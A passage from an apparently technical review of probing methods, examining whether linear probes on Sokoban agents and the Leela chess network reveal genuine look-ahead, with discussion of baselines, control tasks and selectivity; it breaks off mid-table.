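Weaker networks solve ordinary levels nearly as often as strong ones. Guez and colleagues found that a plain convolutional network solved 92% of ordinary levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and a network without memory solved 97.9%. On medium levels, the DRC solved 76.6% and the network without memory solved 59.4%. These results suggest that a probe's average score on ordinary levels comes largely from easy positions. They don't prove that fixed rules are enough, because the simpler networks have several layers and may look ahead a little themselves.

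Taufeeque and colleagues say that the hard levels require long-term plans because greedy play cannot solve them. They contrast this with the work of Bush and colleagues, who they mistakenly say evaluated their probes on simple toy levels. Bush and colleagues used handcrafted levels for their interventions, but took their probe data from 4,000 episodes on ordinary Boxoban levels.

Choosing hard levels also does not make every label hard. One wrong push can ruin a level, so a nearest-target rule might predict 27 of 30 pushes correctly and still fail. The level would count as hard even though 90% of its pushes are easy to predict. The agent's failures add more easy labels. When the DRC has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until the time limit, which is 120 steps in their evaluations. If it pushes no more boxes, the correct box label for every square is "never" from then on. To isolate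 the difficult futures, a researcher has to apply the heuristic to each label separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues also left out the first five steps of each episode, because the network is still forming its plan then. This is reasonable if the aim is to read a finished plan, but it makes the test easier. The agent has the most future left to predict at the start of an episode, and in their measurements the decoded plan is inaccurate at first and improves over the following steps. Because the agent is also most likely to be working out its plan during those early steps, it would be more informative to keep them and report their scores separately.

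The published scores do not show which choice of levels is more demanding, because the agents differ and so do the F1 calculations. Bush and colleagues use macro F1, while Taufeeque and colleagues pool the predictions for all answers before computing a single F1, which gives common answers more weight. Neither group reports the probe's score on the squares where a nearest-target rule fails.

### Too few patterns or too few steps

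Guez and colleagues express, in general terms, the intuition behind filtering positions with a weak network. A simple function should struggle to give accurate answers across an enormous range of positions, while a planner can work out each answer when it is needed. If the small network fails on a position and Leela succeeds, Leela is presumably working out part of the answer in this way.

The small network may fail simply because it has stored fewer patterns than Leela. If it had learned 1,000 tactical patterns and Leela had learned 100,000, the filter would remove the puzzles that the 1,000 patterns solve and keep those that need one of the other 99,000. Leela could then solve every remaining puzzle by recognition, without working through any moves. Many chess players would recognise the knight sacrifice on g6 as a stock pattern that draws a pawn away and lets the rook give checkmate. The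 small network might also fail because it is convolutional and may need several layers to combine information from opposite sides of the board, which Leela can do in a single attention layer.

When Jenner and colleagues filtered the puzzles, they found that a large network solves thousands that a small one cannot. True planning and sophisticated pattern matching both predict this result, so more puzzles of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Cruz studied the same positions in much more detail and still could not definitively say which explained Leela's behaviour.

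The filter still makes it unlikely that the probe succeeds by using a rule simple enough for the small network to have learned, because the small network assigns the solver's moves little probability even when given the position in which each one is due. A sceptic would have to propose richer patterns that predict the third move from the starting position. The filter also keeps easy puzzles from diluting the later experiments in which Jenner and colleagues intervene on Leela's activations. They use the small network again to choose the altered positions for those interventions.

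Repeating the selection with larger and larger weak networks would be more informative than filtering once. A researcher could plot the probe's accuracy on the remaining positions each time. If its advantage faded as the filtering network grew, stored patterns would be the more likely explanation. If the advantage persisted, explaining it by stored patterns would require assuming a larger and larger store of them, although the test could never rule out patterns that only a network as large as Leela could store.

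It would be better still to compare two networks of the same size that differ in how many steps they compute. The DRC design allows this because repeating a layer adds computation without adding weights. Guez and colleagues trained one version that runs a single layer once per move and another that runs it nine times. They compared how well the two versions play but did not use them to select levels. Levels that only the nine-step version solves would be better evidence that sequential computation is needed than levels that a much smaller network fails, because the two versions have equal room for stored patterns. Even this filter would not be conclusive, because the network could use the extra steps to recognise more complicated patterns in the present board or to work out future moves.

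## Baselines from raw inputs, untrained networks and shallow networks

A probe that scores well on hard positions may itself be computing the future from the position encoded in the activations. To check this, researchers give the same kind of probe something other than the fully trained network's activations and see how much of the score remains. Each substitute preserves only some of the conditions behind the original score.

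| Baseline | What stays the same | What it removes | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Labels, episodes, kind of probe | All of the network's processing | Bush and colleagues |
| Randomly initialised copy | Labels, positions, architecture, size of probe | Everything the network learned in training | Jenner and colleagues |
| Earlier layer | Labels, trained network | The processing in later layers | All three groups |
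| Shallower trained network | The game, the training method | Some steps of computation (but the agent's behaviour changes too) | Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Earlier checkpoint | Architecture, number of weights | The rest of training (but the behaviour changes too) | Bush and colleagues |
| New network trained on the probe's labels | Input, labels | The original network | None of the three |

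No group ran all three baselines. Jenner and colleagues report no probe on the raw chess position, and Bush and colleagues report none on an untrained Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues did use randomly initialised probes, but only as random directions for steering the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues report scores for their box-direction probe without a raw-input or untrained-network baseline.

### The chess probe on a trained and a random Leela

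To predict where the third move lands, the chess probe gives each square *y* a score that combines the activations there, *h*ᵧ, with those on *t*₁, the square where the first move lands:

score(*y*) = (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ₁) + *c*

The constant *c* is the same for every square, so it cancels when the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the prediction depends only on the product. Jenner and colleagues modelled the probe on an attention head, but they trained new matrices *U* and *V* rather than reading the prediction directly from that head, because it had not been optimised for this purpose.

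The probe's accuracy mostly increases from layer to layer and peaks after layer 12, where it predicts the landing square correctly in 92% of test puzzles (±1 percentage point). The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reaches 15% (±2). A second probe, for the starting square, relies on the first probe's output, so an error in the first can cause an error in the second.

The margins are two standard errors and include both the variation between five training runs and the uncertainty from a finite test set. The test set has about 6,750 puzzles, so its uncertainty alone would give a margin of less than one point. Variation between runs accounts for most of the margin on the random copy. Both sources of error are small compared with the gap of 77 points.

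Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe on the random copy is nearly ten times as accurate as chance. It can do this because an untrained network still passes its input forward. For each square, Leela receives zeros and ones that mark which piece stands there, along with 64 more that mark which squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. A linear map with random weights scrambles these numbers across the 768 activations, which are more than enough to preserve them all. Each later layer adds its output to the existing vector, so much of the input survives, mixed with random combinations of information from other squares.

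Suppose the random layers did no mixing at all, so that *h* = *A x*, where *x* is a square's input and *A* is the random map. The score would then be

score(*y*) = *x*ᵧ · (*M x*ₜ₁) + *c*, with *M* = *A*ᵀ*U*ᵀ*V A*

Each entry of *M* is a weight for a pair of input features, one on the candidate square and one on the square where the first move lands. The probe could learn, for example, that the third move often captures an enemy piece or tends to land within one move of *t*₁. Guessing evenly among six or seven squares would give an accuracy of about 15%, and such clues might well narrow the choice that far. The formula also supplies *t*₁ in both cases, so even the probe on the random copy is given part of the solution.

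Jenner and colleagues conclude that the probe alone cannot explain the result, and the comparison supports this well. Both probes had the same number of weights and the same information about the board, so the 77-point gap comes from what Leela learned. The size of the gap depends on the kind of probe, however. A large neural network used as a probe might learn to solve some puzzles from the scrambled board, which would raise the lower figure without changing Leela. Control tasks, which keep the trained activations and randomise the labels, test the probe's own capacity more directly.

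The random copy is also an imperfect substitute for the raw position, because random mixing may obscure information that a probe could have read from the original input. Replacing *h* with *x* in the formula would give a raw-input baseline for chess with almost no extra work. Its score would probably be far below 92%, but it might differ noticeably from 15%.

### How much of the board a raw-input probe sees

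Bush and colleagues trained their baseline probes on the symbolic board, which uses seven numbers per square to record whether it is a wall, an empty floor square, a box, a target and so on. They published precision, recall and F1 for each answer, and the table below gives the macro F1 calculated from those scores. The results are for the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off each square, using the second of the agent's three layers.

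| Answer | One square, activations | One square, raw board | 3×3 patch, activations | 3×3 patch, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Up | 0.913 | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.398 |
| Down | 0.926 | 0.000 | 0.935 | 0.425 |
| Left | 0.925 | 0.000 | 0.935 | 0.407 |
| Right | 0.916 | 0.308 | 0.938 | 0.419 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.93** | **0.25** | **0.95** | **0.52** |

Both raw-board probes score above 0.96 on the "never" row, so that row alone would make the raw board look almost as good as the activations. The published precisions and recalls imply that about nine in ten squares have this label.

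The one-square probe on the raw board receives only the state of that square, which has seven possible values, so the probe amounts to a list of seven answers. It never answers "up", "down" or "left", and it answers "right" on about two squares out of 64. These squares almost certainly hold the boxes that are not yet on targets. Such a box will usually move, but its square doesn't indicate which way, so the probe gives the same direction every time and is correct 27% of the time.

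The results for the agent's own movements support this reading. The one-square probe on the raw board again predicts only "never" and "right", and its precision on "right" is again exactly 0.2707. This is expected if it predicts "right" on the same squares in both tasks. When the agent next steps onto a square that holds a box, it pushes the box off in the direction it is moving, so the two labels agree on every such square.

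A 3×3 patch shows whether a wall blocks the box on one side, whether the agent is already next to the box, and whether a target is adjacent. This wider view raises the baseline's macro F1 from 0.25 to 0.52, but raises that of the probe on the activations by only about 0.01. The same network's apparent advantage over the baseline therefore shrinks from 0.68 to 0.42.

The larger gap comes partly from an unfair comparison. The 32 activations on one square result from nine layers of computation per move, accumulated over all the moves so far, and can contain information from the whole board, while the one-square baseline uses only the raw input for that square. Even if the network only copied the state of neighbouring squares into each square, a one-square probe on its activations would beat a one-square probe on the raw board without any look-ahead. A raw-input score therefore means little unless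 the researcher also reports how much of the board the probe received as input.

The agent-movement labels show the same pattern. Widening the probe's input from one square to a 3×3 patch raises macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.89 at the second layer and from 0.23 to 0.46 for the raw-board baseline.

### Wider probes and a network trained on the labels

Bush and colleagues also trained probes on 5×5 and 7×7 patches and found that widening the patch improves the raw-board baselines much more than it improves the probes on activations. They give these scores only in a plot, but the trend supports their conclusion that the agent stores its prediction about a square at that square. If the agent had spread the information over neighbouring squares, widening the patch would have clearly improved the activation probes.

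A 7×7 patch reaches three squares in each direction. If a box is five squares from its target, the target lies outside that range, so even this baseline lacks information that a simple nearest-target rule would need. Covering the entire 8×8 board from any square takes a 15×15 patch. With seven numbers per square and five answers, such a probe would have 15 × 15 × 7 × 5 = 7,875 weights, only 35 more than the 7×7 probe already trained on activations, which has 7 × 7 × 32 × 5 = 7,840. The study did use a full-board baseline for the other task it tested, predicting the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead.

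A linear probe would still be weak if it saw the whole board. It adds up a separate contribution from each square, so it cannot represent that a wall matters only when it stands between a box and its target. A probe on any network that combined information about the box, the wall and the target would have an advantage over this baseline, as in the corridor example, where the network computed which way to step.

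A stronger baseline replaces the linear probe with a new network, trained from scratch to predict the labels directly from the board. It gets the same amount of data and has the same number of weights and layers as the original network. The labels require no manual annotation, because the trained agent can play as many episodes as needed. The new network should also receive the earlier boards in the episode, since the DRC agent has a memory of them.

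The data budget is the easiest part of a baseline to get wrong. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 106,600 steps, while the agent had learned from 250 million, over 2,300 times as many. A new network trained only on the probes' data might fail for lack of examples, and its failure would be misread as evidence that the future is hard to predict.

How to interpret the result depends on the new network's depth. If a network with two or three layers matched the probe on the agent's activations, the future would be statically predictable, and the probe's success would not be evidence of look-ahead. If only a network as deep as the agent matched it, predicting the future would seem to require a long computation, but the new network might itself be looking ahead. A researcher would therefore learn most from a series of networks of increasing depth, each trained on enough data.

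None of the three groups ran this comparison. The closest published result is from Chung and colleagues, who saw a moderate improvement when they gave an agent's hidden states to a network that already took the board as input. Their result is not directly comparable with the gap in the table above, because they predicted a timed sequence of moves rather than directions for each square.

An untrained copy of the Sokoban agent would take less work to add. It would correct the mismatch in how much of the board each probe can use, because even random layers spread information between neighbouring squares. The researcher would have to feed it the boards from the trained agent's episodes and keep the trained agent's labels. If the untrained copy chose its own actions, it would move at random, and a low probe score would reflect that unpredictable behaviour.

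### Earlier layers and shallower networks

Comparing layers of the same network keeps the labels and the episodes fixed. In Leela, probe accuracy rises up to layer 12, which shows that successive layers make the third move easier to read. The comparison is less useful for the DRC agent, where probes on box pushes score 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 at the three layers, because the first layer probed is not an early stage of processing. Bush and colleagues probed the layers after the last of the agent's three ticks per move, when the first layer is the seventh of nine steps in the computation and has also received the top layer's output from the previous tick.

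Bush and colleagues trained two further agents that separate these effects, each for 100 million steps. One has nine different layers that run once per move, and it solves 94.2% of unseen levels. Its probes clearly beat the raw-board baselines only at layers 6 to 8 for box pushes and layers 8 and 9 for the agent's movements. The other has a single layer that runs nine times per move, and it solves 84.9%. Its probes also strongly outperform the raw-board baselines. This agent reuses one set of weights at every step, so it has less room for stored patterns than the nine-layer agent. These probe results are therefore some evidence against the idea that a large store of patterns is needed for probes to predict the future, though they don't rule out a small store.

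They found a similar progression in a network without memory, made of 24 residual blocks (groups of layers whose output is added to their input). Probes for box pushes improve until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements until about the sixteenth. After that, both get worse, perhaps because the last blocks only have to produce the next move. The order of the two peaks suggests that the network determines where the boxes will go before it determines how the agent will get there.

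Taufeeque and colleagues compared their main agent, DRC(3,3), with two other trained networks. They trained each network for about two billion steps. In DRC(3,3), the first 3 is the number of layers and the second is how many times those layers run per move.

| Network | Weights | Layers run per move | Medium levels solved | Box-direction probe F1 | Levels used for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
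| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 9 | 76.6% | 86.4% | Hard |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 1 | Fewer than the residual network | 72.3% | Medium |
| Residual network, no memory | 3.07 million | 27 | 59.4% | 84.5% | Medium |

DRC(1,1) does worst, as expected if predicting the future takes several steps of computation. Its probe predicts box pushes well over short distances but does worse than the DRC(3,3) probe on distant ones. DRC(1,1) is not a strictly shallow baseline, though, because its memory carries results from one move to the next, and after ten moves it has run its layer ten times. The probe's F1 rises when the experimenters hold the agent still at the start of a level, which shows that the network uses this extra depth.

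The residual network is deeper per move than DRC(3,3), so the comparison tests memory more than depth. The 84.5% comes from a probe that reads every layer's activations at once, or 1,024 numbers per square compared with 192 for DRC(3,3). The best single layer gives 63.9%, so part of the probe's success depends on combining information from different layers, which is easier with five times as many weights.

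The scores in the table are also not like for like, for three reasons:

- Hard levels may contain futures that are more difficult to predict than those in medium levels, which would understate the advantage of DRC(3,3).
- Each probe predicts the behaviour of its own network. A weak agent with rigid habits can be easier to predict than a strong one, so a high F1 may reflect predictable play as much as a good internal representation.
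- The method for computing F1 leaves some doubt about what the scores mean. Taufeeque and colleagues say that they pool every possible answer before computing it. If the pool included "never", each wrong prediction would count once as a false positive and once as a false negative, and F1 would equal plain accuracy. A probe that always answered "never" might then score about 90%, since most squares carry that label and the 36 edge squares are always wall. They presumably left "never" out.

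A baseline that always gives the most common answer would have removed the doubt about F1. For another probe, which predicts whether the agent is walking in a circle, Taufeeque and colleagues did report a baseline that always answers "yes". The probe reaches an F1 of 31.0% and the baseline 12.8%, and they conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

Jenner and colleagues did not train probes on the small chess network they used to filter the puzzles. Doing so would show whether the third move can also be decoded from a much smaller network on puzzles that network cannot solve.

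### Checkpoints through training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained network, after every million steps for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training steps. They ran each checkpoint for 1,000 episodes to train probes and 500 to test them. They had to train new probes for each checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training.

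Macro F1 rises at all three layers and for both labels, mostly early in this period. After 50 million steps it is still somewhat below the finished agent's score. The increase shows that the future becomes easier to decode as the agent learns to play, which fits the large gap between trained and random copies of Leela.

The early scores are hard to interpret because the agent's representations and the predictability of its behavior both change during training. An agent that has barely started learning moves erratically, so its future may be unpredictable from any source, even with a perfect linear probe of its activations. A low F1 at that stage could mean that the agent doesn't represent its future or that its behavior is too inconsistent to predict. A raw-board baseline for each checkpoint would help, because its score would fall along with predictability. Another option is to run every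 checkpoint on the finished agent's episodes and keep the finished agent's labels, so that only the representation varies. Bush and colleagues report neither control.

They did compare each checkpoint's macro F1 with a measure of planning-like behaviour, the share of 1,000 medium levels that the agent normally fails but solves when given five thinking steps (extra steps at the start when it computes but cannot move). The two are strongly correlated across checkpoints at every layer. This is consistent with the agent using what the probes read, but it is weak evidence on its own because many abilities improve during early training, and any two of them will correlate. The 50 checkpoints also come from a single training run, so they are not independent observations.

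An early rise in F1 is also expected without look-ahead, because the agent learns easy levels faster than hard ones. In the training records of Taufeeque and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solves 95.4% of ordinary levels after 100 million steps and 99.3% after two billion. On medium levels, it goes from 47.9% to 76.6%. Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary levels, so the early rise in F1 may largely reflect the agent learning the easy futures. Separate curves for the pushes that a nearest-target rule gets wrong would show when the difficult futures become readable.

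### How a static guess can beat every published baseline

Suppose a Sokoban network learned a single fixed rule. For each box, it finds the nearest target by counting rows and columns, marks a route along the row and then along the column, and pushes the box along the marks. It never checks whether a wall blocks the route or whether a push would trap another box. It does no look-ahead, yet a probe on its activations would pass every control that the three groups ran:

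1. A raw-board probe that sees a small patch would do worse, because most targets lie outside the patch.
2. A probe on an untrained copy would do worse, because random layers do not find the nearest target.
3. A probe on early layers would do worse, because information about a distant target needs several layers to reach the box.
4. A probe on a shallower network would do worse for the same reason, at least in the first few moves.
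5. A probe on an early checkpoint would do worse, because the network would not have learned the rule yet.

If a probe on the trained network beats these baselines, training has made the future easier to read than it is from the board, random features or a shallow network. The probe is also unlikely to have worked out the answer by itself. But the network could have learned either to work through the steps or to guess the future well without doing so.

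Comparing the original network with the new one trained on the labels could reveal this guess. Even a small new network would learn the nearest-target rule from enough episodes, and the original network would lose its advantage. A small network would not reveal a guess that drew on a large store of patterns, and such a guess can also pass the filter for chess puzzles.

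## Control tasks and shuffled labels

A control task keeps the trained network's activations and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. If a probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, it may have learned to compute the real ones itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to study ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it.

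### A random but fixed label for every word

Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's vector and predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. A probe could do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag, even if the vector contained nothing about grammar. The control task measures how well the probe can memorise in this way:

1. List the word types, meaning the distinct words in the vocabulary. If "run" occurs five times, it is still one type.
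2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the real frequencies so that common tags stay common.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo was not trained on the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The probe can do this only for words in its own training data, which limits its accuracy on the control task.

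| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang infer that the multilayer probes' small advantage on the real task may come from their extra capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and hidden units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

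A second task is more relevant to chess. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and one version scored pairs of words with a bilinear formula, the form that Jenner and colleagues later used to link two squares of the chessboard. This probe reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout.) A bilinear probe can therefore memorise a lot, though the chess probe is more limited because its matrices have a lower rank. None of the three groups that probed Sokoban agents and Leela reports a control task.

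Selectivity can also separate networks with similar accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained recurrent network, which received ELMo's own word vectors as input, tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, that layer would seem to add almost nothing. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there relied less on it.

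### What plays the part of the word type

A control task for a planning probe needs something that recurs across levels, as words recur across sentences, and that the probe might recognise from the activations. The researcher's choice of this recurring feature largely determines the result.

| Type | Control label | What a high control score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| State of one square (wall, box, target and so on) | One random direction for each of seven states | Very little, because almost any probe can store seven answers |
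| 3×3 patch around a square | One random direction for each distinct patch | The probe can recognise local patterns and memorise an answer for each |
| Square on the board | One random direction for each of 64 squares | The activations reveal which square the probe is reading |
| Time step | One random direction for each step number | The activations reveal how much of the episode has passed |
| Whole board | One random direction for each position | A leak between training and test levels, since new levels contain new boards |

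The 3×3 patch is the closest match to a word. With seven possible states per square, about 40 million patches are possible, but far fewer occur in play, and the common ones occur in most levels. The researcher randomly assigns each patch a direction or "never" and uses this fixed table to relabel every square of every training and test episode. The two sets must still use different levels, but they must have patches in common. Apart from lucky guesses, control accuracy can't exceed the share of test squares whose patch appeared in training.

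Skewed labels are a bigger problem for control tasks in Sokoban, where most labels are "never", than in language. If the control randomly assigns "left" to the most common patch, perhaps solid wall, then "left" may become a common answer and the control's macro F1 will not be comparable with the real task's. A researcher can average the results over several random label assignments, or restrict both tasks to floor squares.

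Elapsed time needs its own check because few squares will be used again late in an episode, so a probe that detects elapsed time can correctly predict "never" more often. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, found a strong version of this problem in language-model agents doing household tasks in a text game. They compared the model's hidden states with and without an earlier exchange in which it had written a plan, and trained a linear probe to predict the size of the difference. The probe explained 85% of the variance on tasks it had not seen, though this figure may be slightly optimistic because they chose the layer using the full dataset. A baseline given only the number of steps since the plan and the square of that number explained 58%.

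How informative the control is also depends on the probe's size. Bush and colleagues' smallest probe has 160 weights, far too few to store random answers for thousands of patches. It would score close to chance on that control, so its selectivity would be close to the highest possible value for any future it can read at all. The control is more informative for the chess probe, which has about 49,000 weights. For that probe, a type could be the kind of piece that moves first and the square it lands on, which gives 384 types. Each type would get a random square as its "third move", and the roughly 15,750 training puzzles would provide about 41 examples per type on average.

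A control task would add little to Bush and colleagues' probes of the agent's action at each future step, because those probes barely beat the raw-board baseline and so have no high score to explain.

### Shuffling the real futures

A simpler control permutes the real labels among the examples. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used it to test whether language models' vectors for place names contain geographic information. They retrained the probe on permuted labels and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Probes predicting whether two countries share a border were 81% to 87% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on the permuted ones. For numerical targets such as coordinates, they replaced the subtraction with one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's, so 1 means a perfect probe and 0 means no improvement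 over the control.

When labels are permuted freely, each country pair gets its own random label, and nothing learned about one pair helps with another. Accuracy on new pairs therefore falls to chance whatever the probe's size, and selectivity equals accuracy minus chance. This control can still reveal a leak between training and test data or a scoring error, but it does not test memorisation in the way that random labels fixed by word type do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs without mentioning that every occurrence of a type must get the same label, so a researcher who followed the description literally would run the weaker test.

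For planning probes, a shuffle can keep more of the structure. The matched-episode control gives each state the true future from another episode, matched on square and time:

1. Pair each episode with a donor episode from a different level. Training episodes get training donors, and test episodes get test donors.
2. For each step *t* and square *q*, replace the label with the donor's label for square *q* at step *t*.
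3. If an episode outlasts its donor, drop the extra steps from both the real score and the control score.
4. Train the same probe on the donor labels and subtract.

For labels that record the agent's next few actions, the donor must be an episode in which the agent stands on the same square at the same step, so the donor may have to change from step to step.

The arrows taken from the donor level still form sensible routes, but for a different room. A probe can predict them only from what is generally true of that square at that time, for example that corners are seldom used. The difference between the probe's scores on the real and control labels therefore measures how much it reads about this particular level, beyond location and elapsed time.

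No study of a planning agent seems to have used this control.

### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran both a fixed-random-label control and a matched shuffle on the same probes. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning. They then copied the hidden state at each token of that reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise.

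A linear probe had to distinguish recovering states from failed ones. Its score was the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Earlier positions in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate there.

Their origin control gives all the states at one position the same random label, while keeping the overall success rate. Position replaces word type, so the probe can succeed only by recovering the position and memorising its label. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there, so the probe can succeed only by predicting that rate. They trained the control probes with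 the same splits and regularisation penalty as the real ones.

| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels, AUROC | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control, AUROC | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control, AUROC | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the states encode position well enough for a linear probe to memorise some arbitrary labels. The within-position control shows that the real success rates by position get a probe only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for every task in both models. Against the origin control, it was slightly negative only for causal judgement in Qwen, where the real probe was barely above chance.

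The within-position control does not remove differences between questions. Some questions may be easy enough that most states in their reasoning lead to the right answer, and a probe could learn to recognise these questions. Shuffling mixes labels from easy and hard questions, so only the real probe can benefit from this. The matched-episode control for Sokoban has the same weakness, since anything about a level that makes its future easy to guess adds to the gap between the real and control probes.

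### The objection from prompting

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which selectivity and the untrained baseline led to different conclusions. Their probe was a prompt of 200 trained vectors, placed in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech, instead of a classifier trained on GPT-2's activations. They compared this with a linear probe and a multilayer one.

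| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Multilayer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

The prompt probe's accuracy on the untrained GPT-2 was barely above the 12.58% scored by always giving the most common tag. It ranks best of the three probes on that test because it learns the least on its own, but worst on selectivity because it scored 74.48% on the control task.

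Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the network, so that only the probe's capacity can produce a high control score. When they repeated the control task on the untrained GPT-2, the prompt's accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% and the linear probe's from 48.75% to 35.76%. The probes had not changed, so the control score must also depend on how easily they can read a word's identity from the activations.

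Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives their linear probe a control-task accuracy of 75.7% on the untrained network but 65.2% on ELMo's second layer. Training made memorising harder here, but easier in GPT-2. Hewitt and Liang treated probe accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation, and they used differences in control accuracy to compare layers, so the objection applies mainly to their stronger claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task.

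Later work has not settled the matter. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, still attributes above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity. Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. They also recommend comparing with random representations and measuring how simple a probe can be while remaining accurate, but they don't discuss what to do when these tests give conflicting results.

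Two Sokoban agents, or two layers, could differ in selectivity because one represents local patterns more clearly, even if the future is equally readable in both. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the real and control scores separately and measuring both on an untrained copy as well.

### A greedy agent with high selectivity

Even a perfect measure of the probe's contribution would not show whether the network looked ahead. Suppose an agent in an open room of 64 squares walks to a target, first along the row and then along the column. Like the agent in the corridor, it computes only its next step. Its last layer contains only the next move, and a researcher probes this layer for the move three steps later.

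The agent turns at most once on the way, so the later move is usually the same as the next one. If the two match on 90% of test steps, a linear probe that predicts the later move by copying the next one is 90% accurate. For the control task, the researcher randomly assigns each of the four directions to 16 squares. The probe cannot recover the agent's square from the last layer, so it can only guess, and it is right 25% of the time if the agent visits all squares equally often whichever way it is heading. Selectivity is 90 − 25 = 65 points, two and a half times the 26.0 of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

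The selectivity figure accurately describes the probe, which did almost no computation of its own. But the agent did no look-ahead either. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the agent's futures, which are easy to predict, and its accuracy on the random labels, which are hard to predict.

Suppose a second agent works out routes around walls and stores them. Its routes turn more often, so the probe correctly predicts the move three steps later only 80% of the time. With the same control score, its selectivity is 55, so ranking the agents by selectivity would put the greedy one first.

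Selectivity can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the greedy agent kept the same rule for choosing moves but had 64 extra numbers in its last layer, one for each square, marking where it stands, a linear probe could learn the random table perfectly. Control accuracy would rise to 100% and selectivity would drop from 65 to −10.

The matched-episode control would not show that the agent is greedy. The donor's target is usually somewhere else, so the donor's moves are hard to predict from this agent's activations, while the agent's own moves remain easy to predict. Comparing the probe with a greedy predictor would show it, because the predictor would get every move right and leave no residual set on which to score the probe.

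Other ways of keeping the probe from computing the plan itself have the same limit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a language-model agent's whole plan in a navigation task. The decoder predicts all the steps at once, because one that predicted them one by one could use its early answers to work out the later ones. This makes the decoder less likely to plan the route itself, but it could still decode a greedy agent's route from a layer that held the target's direction and distance.

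### A control label computed by a fixed rule

One control changes the text instead of the labels. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes on general text to predict the word piece a language model will produce some distance ahead, and uses them as a negative control for probes that predict the rhyming word of a coming line. The probes must also beat a baseline that uses only how common each word piece is. Ordinary prose gives a model less reason to choose a word in advance, so this comparison tests for planning more directly than random labels do. But a rhyme is also easier to guess than an ordinary word, because the previous line fixes its sound.

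A more direct control for Sokoban would be a label that is as easy to compute as a greedy future but does not record what the agent does. None of the studies above has run the design proposed here. A fixed rule turns the current board into a map of arrows like the one for box pushes, with the same five possible answers for each square. One such rule is the nearest-target rule from the previous section, which draws each box's route ignoring walls. A second rule does the same for the second-nearest target, which takes about as much computation but should be less useful to the agent. The researcher then trains the same probe on each map, using the same training levels.

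Suppose the probe's macro F1 on the real future is 0.93. The scores on the two rules could fall into several patterns:

| Nearest target | Second-nearest target | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.93 | The activations make many facts about the board easy to read, and the future may be one of them |
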